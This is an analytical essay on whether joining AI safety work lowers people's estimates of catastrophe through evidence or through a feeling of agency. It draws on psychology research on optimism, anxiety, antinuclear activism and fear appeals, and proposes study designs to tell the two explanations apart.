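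Dewberry and Richardson questioned some students immediately before an end-of-year exam in 1990 and others two or three weeks after it. Students questioned before the exam were more anxious and thought misfortunes more likely to happen to them than to the average student, while those questioned afterward thought the opposite. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that the difference between the groups accounted for 34% of the variation in students' estimates of their own risk, but only 7% of the variation in their estimates for the average student. The effect on personal estimates is large, but anxiety may not explain all of it, because finishing an exam also removes some real dangers.

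Taylor and Shepperd (1998), in *Bracing for the Worst*, avoided this difficulty by using an invented medical condition. They told all participants that 20% of students test positive for it. Participants who did not expect to be tested estimated their own risk at close to 20%, while those who expected a test gave reliably higher estimates. Having a test does not make anyone more likely to have a condition, so nothing they had been told justified the higher estimates. Anxiety accounted statistically for the effect of believing that the condition was serious, as it did for the effect of timing. But the researchers measured anxiety instead of assigning it, so something that accompanies anxiety, such as picturing a bad result, could have caused these effects.

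A later experiment by Shepperd, Grace and colleagues, *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, changed how people explained their anxiety. The researchers gave students a cup of decaffeinated coffee and a 40-question intelligence test. Afterwards, they told some students, falsely, that the coffee was strong and might make them tremble and feel anxious, and told the others the truth. Some students expected their test results in three days and others within moments. All then predicted their scores. The table shows how far the average prediction was above or below the average score for the 101 students in the analysis.

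| | Results in three days | Results within moments |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the coffee was decaffeinated | 3.0 points too high | 0.5 points too low |
| Thought the coffee was strong | 2.5 points too high | 2.4 points too high |

Students who could blame the coffee for their nerves stayed optimistic until the end. The others seem to have taken their nerves as a sign that they had done badly. Each group had only about 25 students, and the main differences barely reached statistical significance. Students expecting immediate results also reported no more anxiety than those expecting to wait, which is awkward for this explanation. If it is right, people's estimates depend on whether they treat their anxiety as information about the outcome, not simply on how anxious they are.

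People may also lower their hopes on purpose, to avoid disappointment. Shepperd and colleagues asked another group of students whether they had ever lowered their prediction of a grade just before getting it back. Of the 96 who had and could explain why, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment, 26% mentioned nerves or insecurity, and 11% mentioned new information. This bracing depends on news being close. Someone who fears a catastrophe at an unknown date can't brace for it in this way, so anxiety may affect their estimate less than the studies of exams and medical tests suggest.

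Abele and Hermer put students into a sad, neutral or happy mood and asked them to estimate their risk of various misfortunes on a scale from 0 to 100. In Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's reanalysis of the data, the average estimates were 33 for sad students, 23 for neutral ones and 21 for happy ones. Only the sad students differed reliably from the neutral group. Relief might therefore lower an estimate that distress has raised, but a good mood may not lower it much below its usual level.

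In practice, control and anxiety may be hard to separate. *Forsaking Optimism*, by Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, describes an experiment in which participants learned that they had an enzyme deficiency and a 50% chance of developing serious medical problems. Those who believed that medication could control the problem thought themselves less likely to develop it. This is one of the few experiments to vary control directly and measure people's estimates of their own risk. However, effective medication is a good reason for a lower estimate. The participants who believed in it also thought the problem less serious, so they may have been less afraid.

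None of these experiments had people take action against what they feared. The patients with panic disorder who wrongly thought they could turn down a gas did become calmer. Research on activists against nuclear war and climate change is closer to a campaigner's situation. If action does calm people, it might be through company, routine or a sense of having done one's duty. A campaigner could then lower her estimate of the risk even while believing that her campaign is hopeless.

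### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the engineer's estimate has fallen from 40% to 25% since she joined a campaign. A researcher could have asked her, before and after she joined, how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody were campaigning or doing safety research. If she has only reappraised the risk, this answer should stay the same, because the work is her only reason for feeling safer. The fall in her ordinary estimate should depend on how effective she thinks the work is, and should disappear if she learns that it has failed. If she is simply calmer, her answer about a world without the work should fall as well.

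If campaigning lowers a person's estimate of a risk by calming her, a holiday or better sleep that relieves her fear as much should lower it about as much. People who join but remain just as frightened should not lower their estimates, however much they believe in the campaign.

A founder's optimism should be specific to her own project. She should rate her group's chances above those of similar groups, while members of those groups rate their own chances more highly. If she joins one of those groups, she should become optimistic about that group instead. Her optimism should lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe most if she thinks the outcome depends on her group.

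The voter's illusion should appear as soon as a person decides to join, before she has done any work or had time to become calmer. It should be stronger in a mass campaign, which depends on many people like her, than in a small laboratory that depends on one good idea. Accurate figures on how many people are joining should remove most of the illusion, even if she remains just as confident in her own abilities.

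## Dangers that everyone shares

A driver who feels in control can think she is less likely to crash than other drivers. Human extinction would affect everyone equally, so a feeling of control could lower her estimate of how likely it is, but not her estimate of her own risk compared with other people's.

Many dangers lie between these two cases. A nuclear war would threaten a whole country, but some people might live through it. A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is the chance that one happens, multiplied by the chance that it kills her if it does. She can try to improve her chance of survival herself, perhaps by building a shelter, but she needs other people's help to make war less likely. Feeling in control of her own survival could therefore make her feel safer without making war seem any less likely. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it depends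 only on how likely it is to happen.

### Private optimism and public pessimism

When a danger is only partly shared, people often expect it to affect others. In Sandlund and colleagues' meta-analysis of climate change research, 65% of participants rated their own risk as lower than other people's. Anthropocene Magazine (2026) describes this as a well-known cognitive bias. Magnus Bergquist, one of the researchers, is more careful, and points out in the AlphaGalileo press release *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* that the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk. The ratings were most distorted when people compared themselves with fellow citizens or with humanity as a whole. Someone in a rich country with a mild climate is probably right to think herself safer than the average person.

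Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022), in *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, studied the same contrast during the pandemic. They surveyed 1,145 Americans in late March 2020, as states were ordering people to stay at home, and 683 of them again a month later. In March, 36% thought they were less likely than others of their age and gender to catch the virus, and 19% thought they were more likely. Yet 90% rated the virus a serious danger to the health of the human population.

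Those two questions were about different outcomes as well as different people, since one concerned infection and the other danger. In April the researchers therefore asked participants how likely "a person" was to catch the virus and how likely they were to catch it themselves. About 61% thought a person was likely to catch it, but only 31% thought they themselves were.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about how much control they felt over their lives in general. People with a strong sense of control tended to rate both their own relative risk and the danger to the public lower. The lower ratings of public danger are more surprising, because Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd had concluded that control mainly affects what people think about their own risk. Globig and colleagues suggest that people who feel in control may believe that others can control outcomes too.

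The link was modest. If 90% of people with a weak sense of control rated the public danger as high, the March results imply that about 84% of those with a strong sense of control would do so. This difference only just reached statistical significance, but the link was clearer in April, when the question was about infection. The April survey also asked people for absolute estimates of their own risk, and these were not significantly linked to control. All these results are correlational, and people with a strong sense of control were also happier and less anxious, so a generally cheerful outlook could explain their lower ratings.

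Estimates of the public danger also fell without any increase in people's sense of control. Between March and April, the share of people who rated the danger to humanity as high dropped from 90% to 84%, while the share with a strong sense of control barely changed (70% and 69%). People may have been getting used to the danger, or may have thought the lockdowns were reducing it. Researchers who followed campaigners for a month without a comparison group could easily mistake this kind of drop for an effect of campaigning.

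People who rated the public danger highly reported more effort to wash their hands and keep their distance from others. How they rated their own risk relative to other people's made no reliable difference. If the same is true of campaigning, people who join a movement against a shared danger will tend to be those who already think it is serious.

### Campaigners against nuclear war

Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s are the closest historical parallel to people who campaign about AI. They wanted to prevent a catastrophe that would affect everyone, and they generally did not expect to survive it.

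Tyler and McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public in 1983. *Scared stiff* (1986), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article advising peace campaigners, summarises their results. Activists were more likely than the public to believe that people could prevent a nuclear war. They also thought war was more likely and worried about it more.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and compared activists with average citizens and with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food.

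| | Can citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | How likely is one? | How much do they worry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | No | No | Fairly unlikely within ten years | Seldom |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | More likely than others think, in some studies | More than others, in some studies |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Relatively probable | Little |

The survivalists believed they could protect themselves, and they were calm about a war they considered probable. Their confidence seems to have reduced their fear but not their estimate of the chance of war. The activists believed that citizens working together could prevent war, but this did not make them think war was unlikely. Neither group fits the simple idea that a sense of control makes a catastrophe seem less probable, though both may have held unusual views before they took any action.

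Fiske thought it was still unclear whether activists gave higher estimates. Two studies found that they did, but she listed an earlier survey of her own as an exception. She also saw reasons to expect either result. Activists often imagine a nuclear war in detail, which could make it seem more likely, but they might also expect their own and other people's campaigning to reduce the odds. The evidence on preventability was more consistent. *People's reactions to nuclear war*, a review Fiske published the following year, again named political efficacy, the belief that one can influence politics, as a characteristic that distinguished active people.

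A small survey in Michigan supports Tyler and McGraw on both points. Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, asked 34 activists and 59 other people how likely a nuclear war was within five years, within 20 years and within their lifetime. The answers ran from 0 ("almost impossible") through 3 ("50-50 chance") to 6 ("almost inevitable"). Activists averaged about 4.0 per question and the others about 2.5. Activists also scored higher on an efficacy scale, which counted disagreement with the statement that "nuclear war is probably inevitable" as a sign of efficacy.

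Neither group was a random sample. Most of the comparison group were students on a course about social movements, who were probably more interested in the subject than the average person, which should have made the gap between the groups smaller. The activists reported stronger emotional reactions than the comparison group on every emotion except depression and helplessness, where the groups did not differ.

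A person can consistently think a war both more preventable and more likely than other people do. Suppose an activist thinks the chance of war is 70% without a mass movement and 20% with one, and that there is a 20% chance of such a movement. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. Her neighbour thinks the chance is 35% whatever citizens do. The activist has far more faith in collective action, but her estimate is much higher because she doubts that enough people will act. If the movement grows, her estimate should fall, while her neighbour's should not.

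### What the surveys can and cannot separate

These surveys questioned people who were already activists, so they have the same weakness as a single survey about vaccination. Activists could be more pessimistic than everyone else even if joining had made them less pessimistic than they were before.

People who leave a movement also complicate the comparison. The campaign to freeze the number of nuclear weapons attracted millions of new activists in 1982. By 1985, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, many could no longer base their hopes on a freeze, and some had become inactive. If people who lose hope tend to leave, those who remain will have more faith in the movement than the average recruit did, even if nobody's faith has grown.

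Belief in a movement's power seems to come before action, at least in part. In *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, Schatz (1991) reviewed research on antinuclear activism and distinguished a general belief that one can influence politics from a belief that one can reduce the threat of nuclear war. The second belief predicted activism more consistently, and in a 1989 study by Lee and Schofield, only it predicted whether people later signed a disarmament petition.

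Belief in oneself is harder to distinguish from belief in the group. In a study by Kanofsky that Schatz describes, antinuclear activity correlated .31 with perceived individual efficacy and .29 with perceived collective efficacy, and the two kinds of efficacy correlated .77 with each other. Schatz suggests that people who agree that "I" can have an impact may be imagining themselves acting with others. If so, surveys would make personal control and collective efficacy look more alike than they are.

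Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 140 adults about the nuclear arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both issues, perceived threat and perceived tactical efficacy, roughly the belief that the available methods work, helped distinguish activists from other people. This again compares groups, and perceived threat is broader than an estimate of probability, since someone can feel more threatened because she thinks the damage would be worse.

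People can also become more afraid of a danger without thinking it more likely. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. In studies that Fiske reviews, viewers became more pessimistic about medical care, food supplies and their own survival after such a war, and some reported more worry. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought war was. In the experiments on exams and medical tests, by contrast, anxious people raised their estimates of their own risk. The film's emotional effects were uneven, however, and perhaps too weak to change an estimate.

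Surveys of American high-school students between 1975 and 1984 also suggest that worrying about nuclear war is different from expecting it. According to a master's thesis by Powell, Diamond and Bachman's analysis separated "nuclear concern", mainly frequent worry about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair", the belief that annihilation was coming. The two had different patterns of answers.

### How helplessness could lower an estimate

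The extended parallel process model, a theory from research on health messages, suggests that some people who feel helpless will give low estimates of risk. If perceived control makes danger seem less likely, these people should instead give the highest estimates. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the model to explain why frightening messages persuade some people and put others off. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how it works.

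A person who hears about a danger first judges how serious it is and how likely it is to affect her. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and asks whether anything can be done. Her answer depends on whether she believes that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that she can carry it out (self-efficacy).

If someone thinks she can deal with a threat, she concentrates on the danger. She accepts that she is at risk of skin cancer, for example, and starts using sunscreen. If the threat seems too great for her to deal with, she concentrates on her fear instead. She may refuse to think about cancer, deny that she is at risk or decide that the message is trying to manipulate her. Witte calls the level of threat at which this switch happens the critical point. Someone who is moderately confident that she can cope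 will take more precautions as the threat grows, until it seems overwhelming and she gives up.

The model implies that a sense of efficacy can raise a person's estimate of risk. A person who feels helpless may say that a catastrophe is unlikely because the alternative is too frightening to accept. Once she finds something useful to do, she no longer needs to deny the danger, and her estimate may rise. If the danger is real, the higher estimate would be more accurate.

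But the model doesn't explain how to compare a feeling of threat with a feeling of efficacy, which have no common unit. Researchers can say after the event that someone who denied a danger must have passed her critical point, but they can't easily predict where that point will be.

The model also doesn't explain collective action well. Witte lists accidents at nuclear reactors and fallout from nuclear weapons among the dangers for which people perceive a high threat and little efficacy. She suggests that people who live next to a reactor may ignore it, deny the risk or protest angrily, and she treats all three as ways of controlling fear. Yet a protest that closes the reactor removes the danger. Her explanation also suggests that protesters should feel helpless, but surveys found that antinuclear activists felt unusually capable of making a difference. The model works best for precautions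 such as sunscreen, which protect the person who takes them.

### Tests of the model

Most tests use fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and usually recommend a way to avoid it. Witte and Allen combined such studies in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). As the model predicts, frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also gave people a strong sense of efficacy, and produced the most defensive reactions when they did not.

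The largest later review supports only part of it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals improved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by .29 standard deviations. They worked better with a statement about efficacy, but even without one they did not, on average, turn people against the advice.

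Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, objected that earlier reviews had not properly separated the two kinds of efficacy. Witte and Allen's final analysis, for example, counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind. Bigsby and Albarracín coded them separately in 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Telling people that the recommended action works made fear appeals more effective. Telling them that they could carry it out made no difference, and neither did casting doubt on whether the action works. That last result is hard to reconcile with Witte's model, which predicts that people who learn a precaution is useless will feel helpless and become defensive.

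A 2014 review by Sheeran and colleagues, which covered more than fear appeals, gives self-efficacy a larger role. Interventions that raised both kinds of efficacy changed intentions and behaviour by .98 standard deviations more than interventions that raised neither. Sheeran and colleagues sorted studies by whether the intervention had raised people's sense of efficacy, while Bigsby and Albarracín sorted them by what the message contained. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a leaflet can tell smokers that quitting is easy without convincing them.

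None of these results shows directly whether efficacy raises or lowers an estimate of risk. The reviews by Tannenbaum and colleagues and by Bigsby and Albarracín measured whether people accepted and followed advice. A woman might ignore advice about skin cancer because she denies the risk, or because she accepts it but thinks sunscreen is useless. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review measured fear, and the typical study was about a mild personal danger. The Bulletin article notes that researchers have, for good ethical reasons, hardly ever tested fear appeals on people who were already terrified.

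The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* tested how fear affects action against a shared danger. Fear made women more active on nuclear arms and men less active. In a statistical model of the same experiment, denial and a sense of power over political events both directly affected people's intentions to act, which agrees with Witte's view that denial and efficacy matter. However, this kind of model can't establish that feeling powerless caused the denial.

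### Avoiding the subject

People who feel powerless against a danger may avoid information about it, which would leave them with a low or vague estimate of the risk. According to the Bulletin article, people try not to think about nuclear war when they feel unable to prevent it, and wanting to avoid the subject also gives people a motive to feel powerless. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had called this condition "psychic numbing".

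Fiske argues that most people pay little attention to politics of any kind, so they need not be suppressing terror when they ignore nuclear weapons. Thinking about the danger is also a poor use of their time if they can do nothing about it. Fiske warns that researchers who work on nuclear war may assume that everyone else is secretly as disturbed as they are.

More recent surveys are ambiguous in the same way. Lytle and Karl, in *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, found that most of the more than 1,500 Americans they surveyed did not think about the risk of nuclear attack. They attribute this to the disappearance of public discussion after the Cold War, and people who seldom hear about a danger have no need to avoid thinking about it.

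A French opinion poll that Witte quotes comes closer to testing what information people want. After the Chernobyl accident, researchers asked people living near two nuclear power stations what they would like to know. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of exposure to radiation. People apparently preferred information they could use, or that at least told them someone was in control. But this preference doesn't show that they were avoiding information about the risk, and many may have thought they already knew enough about it.

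A better test would give everyone the same frightening account of a danger, tell a random half that effective action is possible, and then offer everyone more information about how likely the danger is. If helplessness causes avoidance, fewer people in the half not told about effective action should accept the offer. They could also decline simply because they see no use for the information, so the researchers would need to check whether those who declined were more afraid.

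### Two predictions for someone who joins

The research on personal risks suggests that joining a movement will lower a person's estimate of the danger, because as she comes to believe that the movement can succeed, events feel more controllable and a catastrophe seems less likely. Witte's model suggests that her growing confidence can also raise her estimate, because she can now face a danger she used to deny.

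The second prediction applies only to people who were afraid, felt helpless and had been playing down the danger. The engineer in the opening example does not fit this description. She already put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and was losing sleep over it, so she showed little sign of denial that the campaign could remove. A colleague who had always changed the subject when anyone mentioned AI risk would fit better.

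The higher estimates of some antinuclear activists do not show whether joining the movement raises or lowers estimates of risk. Their estimates may have risen when they joined, as Witte's model would suggest. They may also have joined because their estimates were already high, and may even have lowered them somewhat since.

Even if researchers interview people before and after they join, the two effects could cancel out. Suppose a woman who feels helpless puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, whether or not anyone campaigns against it. After joining a movement, she admits that the chance would be 50% if nobody acted, but she expects the movement to remove two fifths of that risk. Her overall estimate is 50% × 0.6, which is still 30%. A researcher who asked only for this figure would conclude that joining had changed nothing. One who also asked, both times, what the chance would be without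 the movement would see her answer rise from 30% to 50%.

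## How large a fall in a catastrophe estimate is justified

The woman in the last example credits a whole movement with removing two fifths of the risk. One person can rarely claim anything close to that. Suppose the risk would be R without her work, and her work removes a fraction d of it. Joining then justifies lowering her estimate by at most R × d. If R is 25% and d is one in a thousand, her estimate should fall by at most 0.025 percentage points, to 24.975%. To justify a fall to 15%, she would have to remove two fifths of the risk by herself.

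The justified fall is even smaller if her earlier estimate already allowed for the chance that she would join. If she had thought this 60% likely, she should already have counted 60% of the reduction, which leaves a justified fall of 0.01 points.

For most people, lowering their estimate by one in a thousand to account for their own work is generous. The forum post *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* offers three rough models of how much one career in AI safety reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe.

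| Assumption | Reduction from one career, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, with diminishing returns | 0.0049 |
| Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut it by 10 points, with equal contributions | 0.0010 |
| The existing 350 people cut it by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of this | 0.0031 for the middle person, 0.0286 on average |

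In the last row, the newcomer who removes 0.025 points is close to the average but contributes about eight times as much as the median person. The post calls these models "extremely naive and simple", and all the inputs are guesses. A commenter adds that other people would eventually have done some of the same research. Still, in the last model all 350 people together reduce the risk by ten points, so the guesses would have to be far too low to justify one person lowering their estimate by that much. A few people, such as a president who could negotiate a treaty, might be exceptions.

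### What evidence can justify

New evidence can justify a much larger change. By Bayes' theorem, someone should lower their estimate from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 15% (odds of 3 to 17) after making observations that are about 1.9 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. That figure is the first odds divided by the second (1/3 ÷ 3/17).

For example, suppose a newcomer puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a powerful AI model has an 85% chance of passing a demanding safety test if no catastrophe is coming, and a 45% chance if one is. Her probability of a pass is therefore 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 45%, or 75%. If the model passes, her estimate of the risk should fall to 0.25 × 45% ÷ 75%, or 15%.

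Few tests are that informative, but weaker evidence adds up. Five independent observations, each 1.14 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, have about the same effect. Hearing about the same encouraging paper from five colleagues doesn't count as five observations, because the reports aren't independent.

To justify the engineer's fall from 40% to 25%, the observations must be twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The same is true of a change that one participant described in *AGI Predictions* (2020), a forum thread where people recorded their estimates. This person had gone from about two thirds to about a half because the big AI projects had safety teams that seemed to be doing really good work. Whether the change was too large depends on how much more likely good safety teams are in a world that avoids catastrophe than in one that doesn't. A factor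 of two isn't absurd, but companies might also hire good safety teams because the danger is serious.

A newcomer may gather plenty of evidence in her first year by reading research, seeing test results and meeting people who build the systems. She can therefore be right to lower her estimate by ten points, even though her own work justifies almost none of the fall. The size of a fall doesn't show whether someone is biased, because a person who lowers her estimate by one point after a year of bad news may be more biased than one who lowers it by ten after a year of good news.

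The direction of the change doesn't show whether the fall is justified either. In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained that a rational person can often predict which way her estimate will probably move, but can't expect it to be lower or higher on average. Before the safety test, the newcomer should think it 75% likely that the model will pass and her estimate will fall to 15%, and 25% likely that the model will fail and her estimate will rise to 55%. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 55% = 25%, the same as her starting estimate.

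Some estimates should probably rise before they fall. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If she passes the place where a sign would have said "no waterfall" and sees no sign, she becomes certain there is a waterfall, and her risk rises to 10%. It falls to zero only when the waterfall turns out to be small. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position, and should become more worried as such systems get closer unless she also finds evidence that they are safe.

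As a check, a researcher could ask someone before she joins what she expects her estimate to be, on average, in a year. If she says 15% but her estimate today is 25%, something is wrong, because she should already have taken into account any evidence she expects to see, and the effect of her own work is too small to explain the gap. She might expect the work to make her feel better.

Newcomers who join in the same year see much of the same news, so a fall in all their estimates isn't strong evidence of bias. The evidence would be stronger if each year's newcomers lowered their estimates by about the same amount, whatever had happened that year.

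### How an average can fall without anyone changing their mind

Surveys usually report a group's average estimate, which depends partly on who is in the group. Suppose that 100 people work in a field, and that half put the risk at 10% and half at 50%, so the average is 30%. If 20 of the more worried people leave, the average of the remaining 80 is (50 × 10% + 30 × 50%) ÷ 80, or 25%. The average has fallen by five points, although nobody has changed their estimate. The median, or middle estimate, falls from 30% to 10%.

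Recruitment can have the same effect. If nobody left but 33 newcomers who say 10% joined, the average would again be about 25%.

Following the same individuals solves this problem only if researchers also keep in touch with those who leave. Suppose that 100 people all start at 30%. Over a year, half of them drop to 20% and the other half rise to 40%, so the average stays at 30%. If 20 of those who became more worried then leave the field, the 80 who remain average 27.5%. A researcher who followed only these 80 would wrongly conclude that working in the field lowered people's estimates by 2.5 points, when on average it had no effect.

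### Estimates with and without the work

A person's estimates with and without further safety work can differ widely, as in the engineer's case. A commenter in *AGI Predictions* put the overall risk of catastrophe at 40%, but at 70% if the AI alignment community did no more work. The commenter then lowered the second figure to 60%, because in the question's scenario only the current community stopped work. Presumably other people could still take up the problem.

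The first pair of figures implies that the community removes three sevenths of the risk, and the second implies that it removes a third. The 60% and the 70% are what *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, a study of advice about mobile phone radiation, calls conditional estimates, like the homeowners' answers that assumed no vaccine against Lyme disease.

The gap between someone's estimates with and without alignment work shows how much they expect that work to help. In *AGI Predictions*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, gave a 93% chance of catastrophe without the alignment community and 53% with it. Another participant pointed out that these figures gave the community a 43% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, but left only a 7% chance that the world would be safe for any other reason. The participant asked why one network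 of people should be so much more promising than everyone else, since anyone who builds a useful AI system has to put some effort into making it do what they want.

Kokotajlo replied that these were quick, intuitive judgments but stood by the 7%, expecting that without the community fewer and less capable people would work on the problem, and less seriously. Kokotajlo was less sure of the other figure, but cited steady progress and the community's influence inside AI companies. The exchange doesn't settle whether the gap between the two figures was too big. But if people in the field overrate the field as founders overrate their own businesses, the mistake should appear in that gap.

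Asking for both figures also helps to explain a later fall. Suppose the commenter who said 60% without the community and 40% overall now says 30% overall. If the first figure has dropped to 45%, the commenter still thinks the community removes a third of the risk, but thinks the danger itself is smaller. If the first figure is still 60%, the commenter now thinks the community removes half the risk. That greater confidence in the community could come from evidence of its progress or from a feeling of agency, and the two figures can't distinguish between these causes.

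### Does the work presuppose that the problem is solvable?

Some people argue that anyone who chooses to work on AI safety must think more effort would make a real difference, because a person convinced that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does should spend her time on something else. If so, this limits how high an estimate people in the field can consistently hold. They might then give lower estimates than equally well-informed people outside it, purely as a selection effect.

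But tractability depends on d, not R. If a person removes one thousandth of the risk, her work lowers it by 0.09 percentage points when the risk is 90%, but by only 0.025 points when it is 25%. A high estimate therefore makes the work more valuable unless the problem is also harder to influence. The problem may well be harder to influence if the risk is high because nobody could control a superintelligent system. But if the risk is high because companies are rushing and few people are working on safety, extra effort could help a great deal.

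The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) offers another reply. In a conversation with Spencer Greenberg, who founded a website of psychological tools, she divides possible futures into those where the problem is hopeless, those where there was never a problem, and those where people's efforts matter. She acts as if she lives in the last kind, because she can't help in the others. She can do this without thinking that such a future is likely. Greenberg agreed that people don't need a high probability of success to have hope or something meaningful to contribute.

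A person can plan entirely for the case in which people's efforts matter without changing her estimate of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that catastrophe will happen whatever people do, a 10% chance that it will be avoided whatever they do, and a 10% chance that it depends on their efforts. If the odds in that last case are even, her overall estimate is 80% + 5%, or 85%, and it stays at 85% even if she plans only for that case.

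The danger is that she will gradually start to believe in the case she is planning for. Her estimate would then fall from 85% to 50%, with no new evidence. An optimist with the first two figures reversed would start at 15%, and the same mistake would raise her estimate to 50%. A feeling of agency should lower both estimates, so the two mistakes make different predictions about optimists. (As in the Lyme disease study, researchers would need a comparison group to allow for extreme answers drifting back towards the average.)

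The forum post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends the same approach as Rodriguez. Its title draws on the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing player. A good player works out what her outs are and plans for drawing one, without fooling herself about the odds. The post is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is very likely doomed and worries that people will escape into comfortable assumptions.

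Several commenters share this worry. One objects that card players know which cards would save them, while people facing AI don't know what would save them and may ruin chances they never noticed. Another recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person can assume something convenient but improbable about once before it becomes a bad idea. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has only a 2.7% chance of being the real one. The post's author replies that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them while doubting the rest.

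### Tests that could separate evidence from agency

If researchers followed newcomers to AI safety for a year and the newcomers' estimates of catastrophe fell, the two explanations would predict different results on several other questions.

| | Evidence lowered the estimates | A feeling of agency lowered them |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who meet mostly bad news | Their estimates rise | Their estimates still tend to fall |
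| Similar people who get the same information but don't join | Theirs fall about as much | Theirs fall less |
| Risk if the field stopped work | Falls if the danger now looks smaller | Stays about the same |
| Dangers that newcomers can't affect | Fall if the evidence bears on them | Barely change |
| Forecasts about the field's progress | Become more accurate | Become too hopeful |

The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed being accepted. Economists have used this design to study Teach For America, a programme that sends graduates to teach in schools in poor areas for two years. The programme scores applicants and accepts most of those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a jump in later beliefs at the cutoff is probably an effect of taking part.

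Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, surveyed applicants to a teaching programme about a year after accepted applicants would have finished teaching. Taking part made people 35.5 percentage points more likely to believe that the achievement gap between groups of pupils is solvable. But only 31% responded, and former teachers may have wanted to give answers that reflected well on the programme.

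*How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2020) found a smaller effect among 19,332 applicants. Participants' average agreement that every American child can attain an excellent education was 77 out of 100, compared with an estimated 66 for similar people who had not taken part. Scoring just above the admission cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only 30 percentage points, because some people declined their offers and others got in with lower scores. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference in agreement between applicants just above and just below the cutoff by about three, so an effect of 11 points implies a difference of only three or four.

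Joining an effort to solve a social problem can evidently make people think it more solvable, and selection doesn't easily explain this. However, people can believe a problem is solvable without expecting anyone to solve it. The teachers had also spent two years in classrooms, where they could see what pupils were capable of. The study's design can show that taking part changed their beliefs, but not whether the change came from this evidence or from a sense of agency.

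An AI safety fellowship could test whether evidence alone lowers estimates by giving some of the applicants it narrowly rejected the same reading, talks and research results as the fellows. If it does, both groups' estimates should fall by about the same amount. If the fellows' estimates fall further, having a role probably matters, although fellows may also learn things from colleagues that the shared material doesn't cover. Rejection might itself make people more pessimistic, so researchers should ask everyone for an estimate before applicants learn the decision.

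Getting enough participants would be hard. If everyone above the cutoff joins, nobody below it does, and people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect. If participation is only 30 percentage points higher above the cutoff than below it, as at Teach For America, the study needs more than 4,000 in each group. Several fellowships would probably have to pool many years of data.

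Asking about dangers that a newcomer can't affect uses what epidemiologists call a negative control. If people who get a flu vaccine also break fewer bones, something else is probably the reason, and it might also explain why they catch less flu. Researchers could likewise ask a newcomer how likely a large asteroid is to hit the Earth this century. Hardly anything she learns in AI safety bears on this, so if her answer falls along with her estimate of AI catastrophe, she may simply have become more cheerful.

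A closer comparison would use another part of the risk from AI. The engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour could estimate the chance that terrorists use an openly available model to make a biological weapon, which her work does little to prevent. A feeling of agency about her work should leave this estimate mostly unchanged. But if she has learned that governments are taking AI more seriously, she may be right to lower it too. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state in advance which bias they expect to detect and in which direction. It also warns that a control can give a false alarm, and that two opposite biases can cancel out. For example, a newcomer might feel more cheerful in general but read alarming reports about biological weapons, so her estimate stays the same.

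Because there are no past AI catastrophes to score estimates against, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI developments over the next six to 24 months, using questions that matter for the estimate of catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views of AI risk.

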